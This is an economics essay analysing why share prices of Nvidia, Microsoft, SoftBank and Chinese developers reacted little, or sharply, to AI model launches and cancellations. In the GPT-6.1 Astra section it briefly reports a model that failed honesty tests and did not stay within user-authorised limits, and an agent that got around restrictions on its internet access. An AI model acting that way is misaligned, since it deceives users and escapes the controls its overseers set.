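A deeper problem with averaging is that surprises should roughly cancel out. Thirty launches that each raised p by two percentage points would take it from 10% to 70%, and investors who revised upwards every time would eventually come to expect the increases. If their expectations are right on average, some launches will exceed them and others will fall short, so the average return will be close to zero even if investors learn a lot from every launch.

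One way around this is to measure the size of the moves and ignore their direction. If half the launches raised p by two points and half lowered it by two points, the chipmaker's average return would be about zero, but the standard deviation of its launch-day returns would be √(2.5² + 3.3²) = 4.2% instead of 2.5%. A difference that large would be easy to detect with 30 launches, but a study that reports only average returns could miss it.

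### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

Finding no significant effect is different from finding that the effect is small, but the two are easy to confuse. A 95% confidence interval, which runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, distinguishes them by showing which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data.

Suppose two studies of the chipmaker both estimate an effect of 0.3%. One covers a single launch, and its interval is 0.3 ± 4.9, or −4.6% to +5.2%. The other covers 30 independent one-day launches, and its interval is 0.3 ± 0.9, or −0.6% to +1.2%. Neither estimate is statistically significant, because both intervals include zero. But the single-launch interval also includes 3.3%, the effect the model predicts, so that result is consistent with either no effect or the predicted one. The 30-launch interval excludes 3.3%, which is evidence that the average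 effect was small.

We can also convert the interval for returns into a range of changes in investors' probability p. If V₁ = 3 and p starts at 10%, each 1% of return corresponds to a 0.6-point change in p. The data for the single launch are therefore consistent with a change in p anywhere from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 3.1. The data for the 30 launches narrow the average change to between −0.4 and +0.7 points, but one or two of those launches could still have had a large effect.

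Nvidia's abnormal return on the day of the o3 announcement was about 0.9%, assuming a β of 2. Subtracting the market's move removes some of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2² × 1²) = 1.5%, so the interval runs from about −2.0% to +3.8%. It also removes some of the effect. If a two-point rise in p lifts Nvidia by 3.3% and the index by 1%, the expected abnormal return is only about 1.4%. Both 1.4% and zero are comfortably inside the interval, so the day's return is almost no help in telling which is closer to the truth.

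### How far other big news has moved the market

All of this depends on made-up values for V₁ and p. A rougher check that doesn't need them is to look at how much the stock market has moved on other news that people considered momentous.

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, started with an almanac's list of important world events from 1941 to 1987. They dropped events that seemed unlikely to affect shares, then kept only those that were the lead story in the *New York Times* and that its business pages described as having a significant effect on investors. This left 49 events. They acknowledge that this selection favours large reactions.

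The S&P index moved by an average of 1.46% on these days, ignoring direction, compared with 0.56% on all days. It moved less than 1% on nearly half of the 49 days. It fell 4.37% on the Monday after the attack on Pearl Harbor and 6.62% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but it moved only 0.27% when the United States bombed Hiroshima and 0.11% when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

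The standard deviation was 2.08% on the event days and 0.82% on all days. If ordinary noise was unchanged on the event days, the news typically moved the index by √(2.08² − 0.82²), or about 1.9%. With V₁ = 1.5, an AI launch would have to raise p by four points in a day to move the index that much. So even a launch that investors took as seriously as some of the biggest political news of the century might have moved the index by only 1% or 2%.

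The comparison is limited because an event can be historic without affecting company profits much, and because investors had partly expected some of these events, especially elections. AGI would presumably affect profits more than most of them did. So although the list shows that important news often moves the index very little, it can't show how much news about AGI should move it.

Cutler and colleagues also tested how much of the market's movement news could explain. They used seven measures of the economy, such as dividends, industrial production and interest rates, to forecast each month's figures, and treated the forecast errors as news. These errors explained only about a fifth of the variation in monthly stock returns from 1926 to 1985, and looser methods raised the share to about a third. They also looked up the *New York Times* explanation for each of the 50 largest daily moves since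 1946. Most of the reasons the newspaper gave were not particularly important. When the index fell 6.73% on September 3, 1946, it reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices."

Later researchers have disputed how mysterious big moves are. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) had trained readers go through next-day newspaper reports on all 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 when the American market moved by at least 2.5%. The newspapers gave no identifiable reason for 17% of these jumps, and that share fell from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years. Journalists can invent reasons. When the market rose about 5% on December 26, 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* described traders as baffled, the *New York Times* credited holiday shopping and the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations. But the reported reasons have some basis, because jumps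 that newspapers attributed to monetary policy happened more often around Federal Reserve meetings.

Only 3.5% of trading days were jumps by this definition. With V₁ = 1.5 and p at 10%, a launch would have to raise p by more than five percentage points to cause a jump on its own. The absence of a jump after GPT-4, o1 or o3 is therefore weak evidence against smaller changes in p.

Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee (2015), in *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices*, disagree with Cutler and colleagues more directly. They find that news about fundamentals largely drives stock prices by changing the market's forecasts of dividends and interest rates. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2013), in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, also find that news matters for individual companies. They used software to separate relevant news stories about a company from irrelevant ones. Compared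 with days without news, the variance of returns was 120% higher on days with relevant news, but only 20% higher on days with only irrelevant news. If the 120% figure held for the chipmaker, the typical effect of relevant news would be 2.5 × √1.2, or 2.7%. The 3.3% expected from a two-point rise in p is not much larger, which is another reason it wouldn't stand out.

*So Many Jumps, So Few News* (2024) used share prices recorded at very short intervals and found that most relevant news quickly led to a price jump, but that the vast majority of jumps had no identifiable public news behind them. A jump in Nvidia's shares near a launch is therefore poor evidence that the launch caused it. The absence of a jump right after news of a launch is more informative, because relevant news usually produces one.

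This makes short windows attractive. A New York trading day has 13 half-hours, so the index's noise over a half-hour is about 1%/√13 = 0.28%, and a 1% rise would be more than three times that. In the two and a half hours after o3's scores came out, the S&P 500 fell slightly. Its noise over that long is about 0.6%, so if investors understood the scores that quickly, they probably raised the index by no more than about 1.2%. With V₁ = 1.5, that rules out a rise in p of much more than two and a half points, but not a rise of two.

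## First explanation: the gains were already in the price

A valuable new model moves share prices only if it is worth more or less than investors expected. The small reactions to GPT-4, o1 and o3 would therefore make sense if investors had expected these advances and share prices already reflected them. But this explanation is vague until we specify what investors expected.

### What investors can know before a release

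Investors can have expectations about when a model will come out, how capable it will be and how much money it will earn. They can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

The date is the easiest to check. In the summer of 2025, people could bet on the prediction market Polymarket about which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, this market began to pick up on August 3, four days before the launch. But the exact date has very little effect on a company's value. If a release adds 5% to that value, a one-month delay at a discount rate of 8% lowers the present value of the gain by about 0.6%, or 0.03% of the company's value. A delay costs more if a rival uses the month to win customers, but we can still learn almost nothing from betting odds on a release date about what investors had paid for.

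Investors can also predict a new model's capability by extending the trend of earlier models. This works when progress is steady. But an investor who extended language models' slow progress on ARC-AGI would have expected o3 to score in the single digits, far below its actual result. Someone who had seen o1's results in mathematics and science three months earlier would have been less surprised.

Earnings are the hardest to forecast. Suppose investors are sure of the release date, expect the model to score 60 on a test, and think each point will bring profits worth $0.10 a share. They will have added $6 to the share price before the launch. If the model scores 70, the share price rises by another $1. If it scores 60 but a price war halves the value of each point, the share price falls by $3, even though investors were right about the date and the score.

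Something like this may have happened to Nvidia. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, on January 27, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value, and the press blamed R1. Anyone could have tried the model in the meantime, so investors apparently took a week to decide what it meant for AI spending. This counts against the claim that investors had priced in GPT-4 or o3 in advance, because it suggests that they can take days to price in even a model that is already public.

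### The correction for anticipation

Economists who study patents face the same problem and have a simple correction for it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated what each of 1.8 million American patents was worth to the company that owned it. The patent office announces new patents on Tuesdays, so they measured how the company's shares moved, relative to the market, from that Tuesday to Thursday. But investors often knew about the application beforehand. If a patent is worth ξ, and investors think the office will grant it with probability π, then the share price already includes πξ. The grant adds only the rest:

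ΔV = (1 − π)ξ

The patent office approved about 56% of applications, so the typical grant moved the price by 44% of the patent's value. To recover the full value, Kogan and colleagues multiplied their estimates by 1/0.44, or 2.27.

The correction can be large. In 1990 the biotechnology company Genex won a patent on a type of engineered protein, and its shares beat the market by 67% in three days. If investors had put the chance of a grant at 56%, the patent was worth about 152% of the company's market value the day before. The share price would already have included about 85 of those 152 percentage points, which shareholders would have lost if the patent office had refused.

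The same formula applies to an AI release. Suppose a company is worth $100 without a new model and $105 with it, and investors think the release is 90% likely. They will pay $104.50. The release then raises the price by only $0.50, even though the model adds $5 of value, while a cancellation would lower the price by $4.50.

An analyst who treated the 0.5% gain as the model's full value would underestimate that value by a factor of ten. By the same reasoning, Nvidia's abnormal return of about 0.4% on the day OpenAI released o1-preview could mean that the model was worth 4% of Nvidia's market value if investors had already thought the release 90% likely, or 40% if they had thought it 99% likely.

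However, the correction also multiplies the noise. With the standard deviation of 1.5% a day assumed earlier for Nvidia's abnormal return, the estimate of o1-preview's value would have a standard deviation of 15% in the first case and 150% in the second. So the formula shows that a small reaction is compatible with a very valuable model, but we can't use it to determine whether o1-preview was one. Kogan and colleagues also had noisy data, since patents accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in returns around grant days. But they could average across 1.8 million patents, while researchers who study AI have only a few dozen releases.

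### What the explanation predicts

The simple formula assumes that investors know what the patent is worth and are unsure only whether the company will get it. With AI models it is often the other way round. Few people doubted that OpenAI would release another model after GPT-4, but they didn't know how good or how profitable it would be. A footnote in Kogan and colleagues' paper gives a version that allows for this:

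ΔV = (1 − π)ξ + π(ξ − ξ̂)

Here ξ̂ is what investors expected the patent, or the model, to be worth. The second term is positive if it turns out to be worth more than expected and negative if it turns out to be worth less. The table applies this to the company above. Investors still think the release is 90% likely and the model worth $5 on average, but now they are unsure about its value.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of the model | Change in share price |
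|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 10% | none | −$4.50 |
| Released, worse than expected | 27% | $3 | −$1.50 |
| Released, as expected | 45% | $5 | +$0.50 |
| Released, better than expected | 18% | $8 | +$3.50 |

The four changes, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. So if investors had priced in AI progress correctly, reactions should average about zero over many launches, though individual launches should still move prices. A model that beats the trend should raise prices, while one that misses it should lower them even if the launch goes smoothly and the model is better than the last one. A cancellation should lower prices by several times as much as an ordinary launch raises them.

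The average return could be slightly above zero and still fit this explanation, because investors may demand some extra return for holding a share through a risky event. But it should not stay far above zero for long.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a weaker test than it seems, even though people had waited for it for more than two years after GPT-4. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* points out that information about how much better the model would be had trickled out for months. By launch day, investors could have known both the date and roughly how good the model was, in which case the formula predicts a small reaction whatever GPT-5 was worth. Even if the model was a disappointment, the leaks could have already lowered share prices, so the launch itself might not have lowered any.

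No published study appears to isolate how the shares of Microsoft or SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that is one of OpenAI's main backers, reacted to GPT-5. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* includes GPT-5 among 24 releases of closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, but averages over 24 releases can't show the reaction to one. A window that opens 15 trading days before the launch would start on July 17, after most of the leaks.

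A longer window wouldn't help. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, the standard deviation over 60 trading days is about 12%, so a 5% effect spread over those three months would be impossible to distinguish from noise. When news about a model leaks slowly, investors can price it in fully and correctly without an event study detecting it.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

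Cancellations should be easier to detect than launches, because the expected loss from a cancellation is much larger than the gain from a launch. On September 28, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed several tests, including tests of its honesty. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

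The market fell on September 28 and 29, but interest rates are the more likely cause. The S&P 500 lost 0.8% on the 28th, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at 7,681 as Rising Treasury Yields Hit Every Sector* (2026) attributed to rising bond yields. On the 29th the index lost another 0.2% and Nvidia lost 0.7%, which Los Angeles Times' *Stocks slip on Wall Street as rising Treasury yields pressure the market* (2026) also attributed to yields. Assuming a β of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return on the 29th was about −0.4%, as small as its gain on the day o1-preview was released.

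Journalists disagreed about whether the cancellation mattered. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) listed it among the AI worries behind the decline on the 29th, along with a warning about existential risk in a leaked draft prospectus for the stock-market listing of Anthropic, a rival AI developer. The Reuters report on the same session, published in The Straits Times as *Equities end slightly lower as bond yields hold near multi-decade highs*, didn't mention the cancelled model.

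The same report listed the day's notable movers, even a used-car retailer and a credit-scoring company, but not Microsoft. *美股收盘*, a Chinese market summary from TMTPost, reports that Microsoft had gained more than 37%, or over $1 trillion, in the third quarter, which implies a value of about $3.7 trillion. A 4.5% fall would have erased more than $160 billion, and Reuters would hardly have left that out. Microsoft's shares rose slightly on September 30. On October 5, Nvidia and the Nasdaq Composite both closed at record highs, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq notches record high close as investors focus on earnings*, though weak employment figures had just made an interest-rate rise less likely.

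The cancellation therefore seems to have had little effect on OpenAI's listed partners, although the explanation predicts that bad news should lower their share prices. There are good reasons not to count this heavily against the explanation.

For one thing, the partners own only part of OpenAI. If the cancellation lowered OpenAI's value by 4.5%, and a partner's stake in OpenAI made up a tenth of the partner's value, the partner's shares should have fallen by 0.45%, which is well within normal daily variation. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, so its loss might be somewhat larger, but probably not ten times larger.

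OpenAI also didn't lose everything it had put into the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that the company planned to train the underlying system further and use it in later versions. If a successor earned the same profits six months late, the delay would cost about 4% of the model's value at a discount rate of 8%, far less than an outright cancellation would. The real loss was probably between the two, because Anthropic released a competing model the same day and could win customers in the meantime.

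Investors may also have already doubted that the October release would happen. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access. If investors thought an October release was only 30% likely, its cancellation would have reduced OpenAI's value by 1.5% instead of 4.5%.

Broader bad news two weeks earlier did move prices. Over the weekend of September 12–13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) reported that SoftBank's shares fell 11.2% that Monday, while Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell 0.8%. It also reported that the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell 5.3%, but the South Korean market as a whole fell 2.5%, so about half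 of SK Hynix's fall may have had nothing to do with AI.

SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). If that stake made up half of SoftBank's value, an abnormal return of −10.4% would mean investors had cut their estimate of OpenAI's value by about a fifth. They could only do this if they had been counting on profits from models that didn't exist yet. This is better evidence for the explanation than anything that happened on a launch day. Still, investors may have been worried about regulation or the dangers that prompted the calls, as well as slower progress.

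Shares of other OpenAI partners have also moved on business news. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026) reported that Microsoft gained 3.7% on September 25 after showing new AI features for its Copilot app. The chip designer Cerebras rose 9% on October 5 after Altman called it a "close partner" on social media. As advances in AI, both announcements were trivial compared with o1 or o3, but investors learned something from them about who would earn money from AI. Perhaps investors had a fair idea of how fast models would improve but were much less sure who would profit.

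### Signs that investors saw the advances coming

Outside testers often use a model before its launch. ARC Prize had already tested o3 when OpenAI's livestream began, so at least a few people outside the company knew the score. But such knowledge affects share prices only if someone trades on it or passes it on, which is risky for testers because companies normally make them promise confidentiality.

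Trading volume might show whether investors suspect that others know more than they do. Kogan and colleagues found that trading in a company's shares dips before it receives a patent and rises afterwards. They suggest that investors may hold back because they fear trading against insiders, and note that a similar dip occurs before earnings announcements. A dip in trading in Nvidia or Microsoft before major AI releases would be a sign that investors knew something was coming and were unsure how good it would be.

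Public information doesn't always make a measurable difference, though. For patent applications filed after November 30, 2000, the patent office published the details 18 months after filing, often well before deciding whether to grant the patent. Investors could then judge an invention's quality in advance, so the grant should have moved prices less. Kogan and colleagues compared applications filed in November 2000 with those filed in December and found no significant difference in how much grants moved prices. If anything, the effect was slightly larger for the December applications. Investors may have already known about the important inventions, because companies like to publicise them, or few investors may have read the applications.

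Much of the gain in AI shares comes between launches, which also suggests that investors anticipate them. Microsoft's 37% rise in one quarter is far larger than any launch-day reaction, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that AI-exposed shares do better than others even in weeks without a major release. Bond yields also start to move several days before a release. Investors had already marked up the shares of firms exposed to generative AI after ChatGPT's launch, more than three months before GPT-4's.

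Gains between launches are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies also report profits, sign contracts and announce products in between, and any of these could have raised Microsoft's value by $1 trillion. Efficient markets also wouldn't climb smoothly towards a launch that everyone expects. If investors knew that a new model would make a share worth 5% more in three months, they would buy the share today and its price would rise at once. A slow climb suggests that investors were learning new things along the way, or were slow to act on what they knew.

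On the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* that he considered it AGI but did "not expect securities prices to move significantly". He thought investors had already priced in rapid progress, and he doubted that the particular date mattered to them.

Cowen's forecast deserves more credit than an explanation made up afterwards. But April 16, 2025, was an especially easy case, because OpenAI had published o3's scores almost four months earlier. Stocks also fell sharply that day over tariffs and chip exports, so nobody can tell whether Cowen was right about o3's effect.

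Cowen also expects little reaction because people will take a long time to learn to use AGI properly, which would delay profits. An investor who agreed might ignore o3 without having foreseen anything about the model, so a quiet day would not have shown which of Cowen's reasons was correct.

### What would refute it

This explanation does rule some things out, so it can be tested, but not by how share prices move after a launch. If they rise, a defender can say that the model beat expectations. If they fall, the defender can say that it disappointed, and if they don't move, that investors had expected a model that good.

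If the gains were already in the price, reactions would not keep going the same way for years. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* provides the best evidence against this explanation, because it found that a gap opened between AI-exposed and unexposed shares around the releases. If investors had priced in each release correctly, this gap should have been close to zero, apart from any reward for risk and the small lead that exposed shares have in ordinary weeks. Investors seem to have underestimated either the models or how much they would earn. However, the gap is only suggestive after adjustments, and a little over two years of releases could easily contain a run of good surprises. The result is some evidence that investors had not priced in all of the gains, but they may still have priced in most of them.

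The explanation would also be less plausible if the size of the surprise had no effect on share prices. Researchers could record forecasts of a model's scores before each launch, then check whether shares rose after models that beat the forecast and fell after models that missed it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* did something similar with bond yields. It found no meaningful difference in how yields responded to models near the frontier and models further behind it, or to releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back. This is a weak test because the estimates were very imprecise and a model's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how far it was from what investors expected.

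A researcher can check whether launch days are unusually volatile without measuring expectations, but may need more launches than the earlier chipmaker example suggested. The outcomes in the table would raise the standard deviation on launch days only from 2.5% to about 3.3%. With 30 launches, the researcher would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference, but a few hundred would be enough. If launch days then were no more volatile than other days, either investors were never surprised, which is hard to believe, or they didn't think the surprises mattered for profits.

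o3's announcement in December 2024 is the hardest of these launches to explain as priced in, because the result surprised even the people who ran ARC-AGI. If investors knew no more than they did, o3 should have raised prices noticeably, unless investors thought its abilities would earn little. Nvidia's return that day was too noisy for this to be a refutation. But anyone who says that o3 was priced in has to believe that shareholders had a better idea of what was coming than the people who tested it.

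Finally, the gains can only have been in the price if AI companies' shares were more expensive, relative to their current profits, than the shares of similar companies with nothing to gain from AI. But a high price doesn't show which gains investors expected. In October 2026, analysts expected S&P 500 companies' profits to be more than 30% higher than a year earlier, largely because of AI-related companies, according to The Business Times. Investors could pay a high price for a few more years of growth like that without expecting AGI.

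## Second explanation: the advance meant little for listed companies' profits

A large technical advance can be worth very little to shareholders. If AGI would do little for a company's profits, V₁ and V₀ (the share's values with and without AGI in the earlier model) are close together, and the price hardly responds to p. With V₁ = 1.05 and V₀ = 1, a launch that raises p from 10% to 30% lifts the price from 1.005 to 1.015, about 1%. An analyst who assumed that V₁ was 3 would infer from the same 1% increase that p had risen by only 0.6 points.

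People who call an advance commercially irrelevant can mean four different things:

- Nobody will pay for the new capability.
- Customers will pay for it, but they will adopt it slowly.
- Competition will pass the gains on to users.
- Somebody will make money from it, but not a company listed on the stock market.

### Payment, delay and competition

In December 2024, it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would pay for o3, because the public couldn't buy it yet and it cost more than a person did to solve the same puzzles. But people do pay for AI models in general. About 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, though they are only 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion.

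OpenAI's revenue grew by about $3.3 billion in the same quarter, but its costs grew by about $4.1 billion, so its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Some of the spending presumably goes towards future models. Still, an investor in 2024 could have predicted that customers would pay for better models while doubting that anyone would profit from them soon.

Slow adoption alone can't shrink a reaction by much, though it is a popular explanation. Suppose an advance will add $1 a share to a company's profits every year, forever. At a discount rate of 8%, those profits are worth $12.50 today. If customers take five years to start paying, they are worth $8.51, so the delay removes about a third of the value. To remove nine-tenths of it, the delay would have to last about 30 years.

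Competition reduces the value of an advance far more than slow adoption does. If the extra $1 starts at once but a rival catches up after two years and drives the extra profit to zero, the advance is worth only $1.78. The two problems also make each other worse. If customers take two years to adopt a new capability and rivals take two years to copy it, its inventor never earns the extra profit.

Two years may be an overestimate. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and science tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. R1 was also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained model for others to run, so it couldn't easily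 have raised its price later.

However, many customers keep paying for the expensive models. In a study Taboga cites of OpenRouter traffic from May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Customers may not want to rebuild their software around a new model, and a bank or hospital needs a supplier it can hold to a contract. But this advantage may be shrinking. The closed models of four leading American companies fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, although the amount of text they processed nearly tripled.

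When competition passes the gains to users, many of those users are themselves listed companies. An insurer that handles claims more cheaply should be worth more. If every insurer uses the same model, though, competition will pass the savings on to policyholders as lower premiums. Living standards, which are part of how transformative AI is defined, could therefore rise a great deal without profits rising much.

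### How much of OpenAI's gain reaches Microsoft

OpenAI isn't listed, so the first place to look for its gains in the stock market is Microsoft. In an October 2025 statement quoted by the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, Microsoft said it owned about 27% of OpenAI, down from 32.5% before recent funding rounds, and valued the stake at about $135 billion. By the end of September 2026 the stake had fallen to 24%, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

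OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports, so Microsoft's 24% is worth about $300 billion. At the start of December 2026, Microsoft itself was worth $3.53 trillion, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) Stock Price Down 2.4%*. The stake therefore makes up 300/3,530, or 8.5%, of Microsoft's value, and

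change in Microsoft's share price = 8.5% × change in OpenAI's value

If a new model raised OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion, Microsoft's shares should rise by 0.85%. OpenAI's gain would be enormous for one launch, but its effect on Microsoft's share price would be too small to detect. If Microsoft's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5%, OpenAI's value would have to jump by about 35% to produce a statistically significant move.

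Microsoft's stake in OpenAI mattered even less when o1 and o3 launched, because the company was worth much less then. Even if the stake had already been worth $135 billion, and Microsoft about $3 trillion, a 20% jump in OpenAI's value would have lifted Microsoft's by only 0.9%. Microsoft rose 0.9% on the day o1-preview launched, but the S&P 500 rose almost as much.

These calculations assume that Microsoft gains only through its shares in OpenAI, but it also earns revenue from the company. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 11% of the total, Infobae reports. Some of this is a share of OpenAI's own revenue, reportedly 20%, although neither company has confirmed the figure. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so a 20% share would be about $2 billion. Most of the other $8 billion Microsoft received was probably payment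 for computing.

If a better model brought OpenAI another $1 billion a quarter, Microsoft would get about $200 million of it, or roughly 0.5% of its quarterly profit of $36.6 billion, before tax. Microsoft would also earn something on the extra computing. But the revenue-sharing payments are capped and required only until 2030, so investors shouldn't value them as a permanent gain. Even a very successful launch would probably move Microsoft's share price by only 1% or 2%.

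Other listed companies have bought stakes in AI developers. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) argues that these stakes are growing and get too little attention. They can matter for reported profits. Microsoft's earnings for the second quarter of 2026 included a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, which added 33 cents to earnings of $4.81 a share, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic.

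Some of the gains do reach the stock market, but the AI developers' shareholders are so large that a gain that would transform a developer barely affects their own value. SoftBank is an exception because OpenAI makes up much more of its value. If the developers list their own shares, as Anthropic is preparing to do, researchers will be able to look at a developer's own share price on the day it launches a model.

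### When information technology arrived

New technology can also lower the value of listed companies if investors expect unlisted newcomers to take their business. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that this happened in the early 1970s. According to their 2000 working paper, the value of the American stock market fell from more than a year's GDP in 1972 to 0.45 of a year's GDP in 1974. It stayed low until the early 1980s, but by 2000 it was more than twice GDP.

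They argue that by early 1973 investors could see that information technology was going to change the economy, and that the large companies of the time lost value because they resisted it. In their account, takeovers might have replaced the resisting managers but were too rare, so many firms stayed inefficient until the mid-1980s. Most of the companies that would make money from computers didn't exist yet or weren't listed, so the index didn't include their future profits. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) makes the same point about innovators in general, who need time to go public or be bought by a listed company.

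A company's share price can fall long before its profits do. If a company pays a dividend of $5 a share each year, with no growth, its shares are worth $62.50 each at a discount rate of 8%. If investors then learn that newcomers will put it out of business in 15 years, the share price falls at once to $42.80, almost a third less, even though the dividends until then are unchanged.

It's hard to be confident that this is what happened in the 1970s, because oil prices also roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974, and inflation was high. Hobijn and Jovanovic say their account explains facts that oil prices, market volatility and bubbles don't, but it requires investors to have foreseen a change about a decade away and known that existing companies would handle it badly. The 1970s are also a single episode, so there is no way to check whether the pattern is regular.

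If this theory is right, a share index is a poor guide to how important investors think a technology is, because the index can fall on good news about it. But the theory doesn't directly explain why the index hardly moved after o1 or o3. That would require the expected losses of some listed companies to roughly cancel the expected gains of others, such as chipmakers. The early evidence on AI also points against the theory, since the firms most exposed to ChatGPT gained relative to other firms after its launch.

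### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If investors care about profits rather than capability itself, they should respond to news about costs and competitors even when a model isn't much better than existing ones. The best-known example is DeepSeek R1, which was about as good as o1 but which DeepSeek claimed to have made very cheaply. The company said training the underlying model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A later account put the computing cost of one of the final stages, which taught the model to reason, at about $294,000. A common estimate for training GPT-4 is $79 million. Most of the figures for DeepSeek came from the company itself, and other analysts later questioned them.

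Prices moved mainly on Monday, January 27, 2025, a week after the release, when Nvidia closed 17.0% below its Friday close. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, attributes the fall mainly to the claims about cost. Analysts had forecast that AI companies would need to buy huge numbers of chips. If a company could build a leading model for a small fraction of the usual cost, those forecasts and Nvidia's share price were too high.

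Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, was a different kind of news. It ranked third on a widely used index of AI capability, but running that index's tests on it cost only 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. R1 had cost about 96% less per token than o1-preview. So K3 told investors little about the cost of AI, but it did show that the world had another company able to sell a leading model. Taboga compares share prices in the two periods:

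| | R1: January 24–27, 2025 | K3: July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese AI developers that were not yet listed in January 2025. Before K3 came out, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the same index, and MiniMax had a niche in open models that accept images and video. Both sold roughly what Moonshot was now selling. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have large shopping, gaming and cloud computing businesses, and their shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that K3 hurt companies that depended on selling a model and had little else to protect them.

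Moonshot's gain doesn't appear in the table because the company wasn't listed. After the release, it was reportedly planning to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. An investor who looked only at listed Chinese AI developers would have seen a successful new Chinese model cut one company's value by a third and another's by a sixth. Hobijn and Jovanovic describe much the same pattern, but over years rather than days.

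The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but the moves in individual shares show that investors distinguished between a threat to chip sales and a threat to rival developers.

Taboga warns against treating these figures as the effects of the two models. He didn't subtract the overall market's movement, and both periods were in earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have pushed prices in either direction, so the true effect of K3 could be smaller or larger than the falls in the table. He also chose the dates by reading market commentary about when prices had moved, which made him more likely to find large moves.

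These warnings matter more for some of the figures than for others. With a β of 2, the market's fall accounts for 3 percentage points of Nvidia's 17% fall in January 2025, which leaves an abnormal return of −14%. That is more than nine times the 1.5% standard deviation assumed earlier, so it can't be ordinary noise, and no other news about Nvidia that weekend obviously explains it. Nvidia's 4.6% fall in July 2026 is much harder to interpret, because the same adjustment leaves −1.6% over two trading days in which chip shares were falling anyway. Zhipu's 35.1% fall is far too large for the general market to explain, though investors may have been looking for a reason to sell a share whose price they already doubted.

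The R1 episode also shows that a large fall in a share price is evidence of what investors expect to happen to profits, and that those expectations can be wrong. Cheaper models did not reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. The amount of text OpenRouter processed each week rose about a hundredfold in the 18 months after R1, partly because lower prices led people to use AI more.

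### Software and services in February 2026

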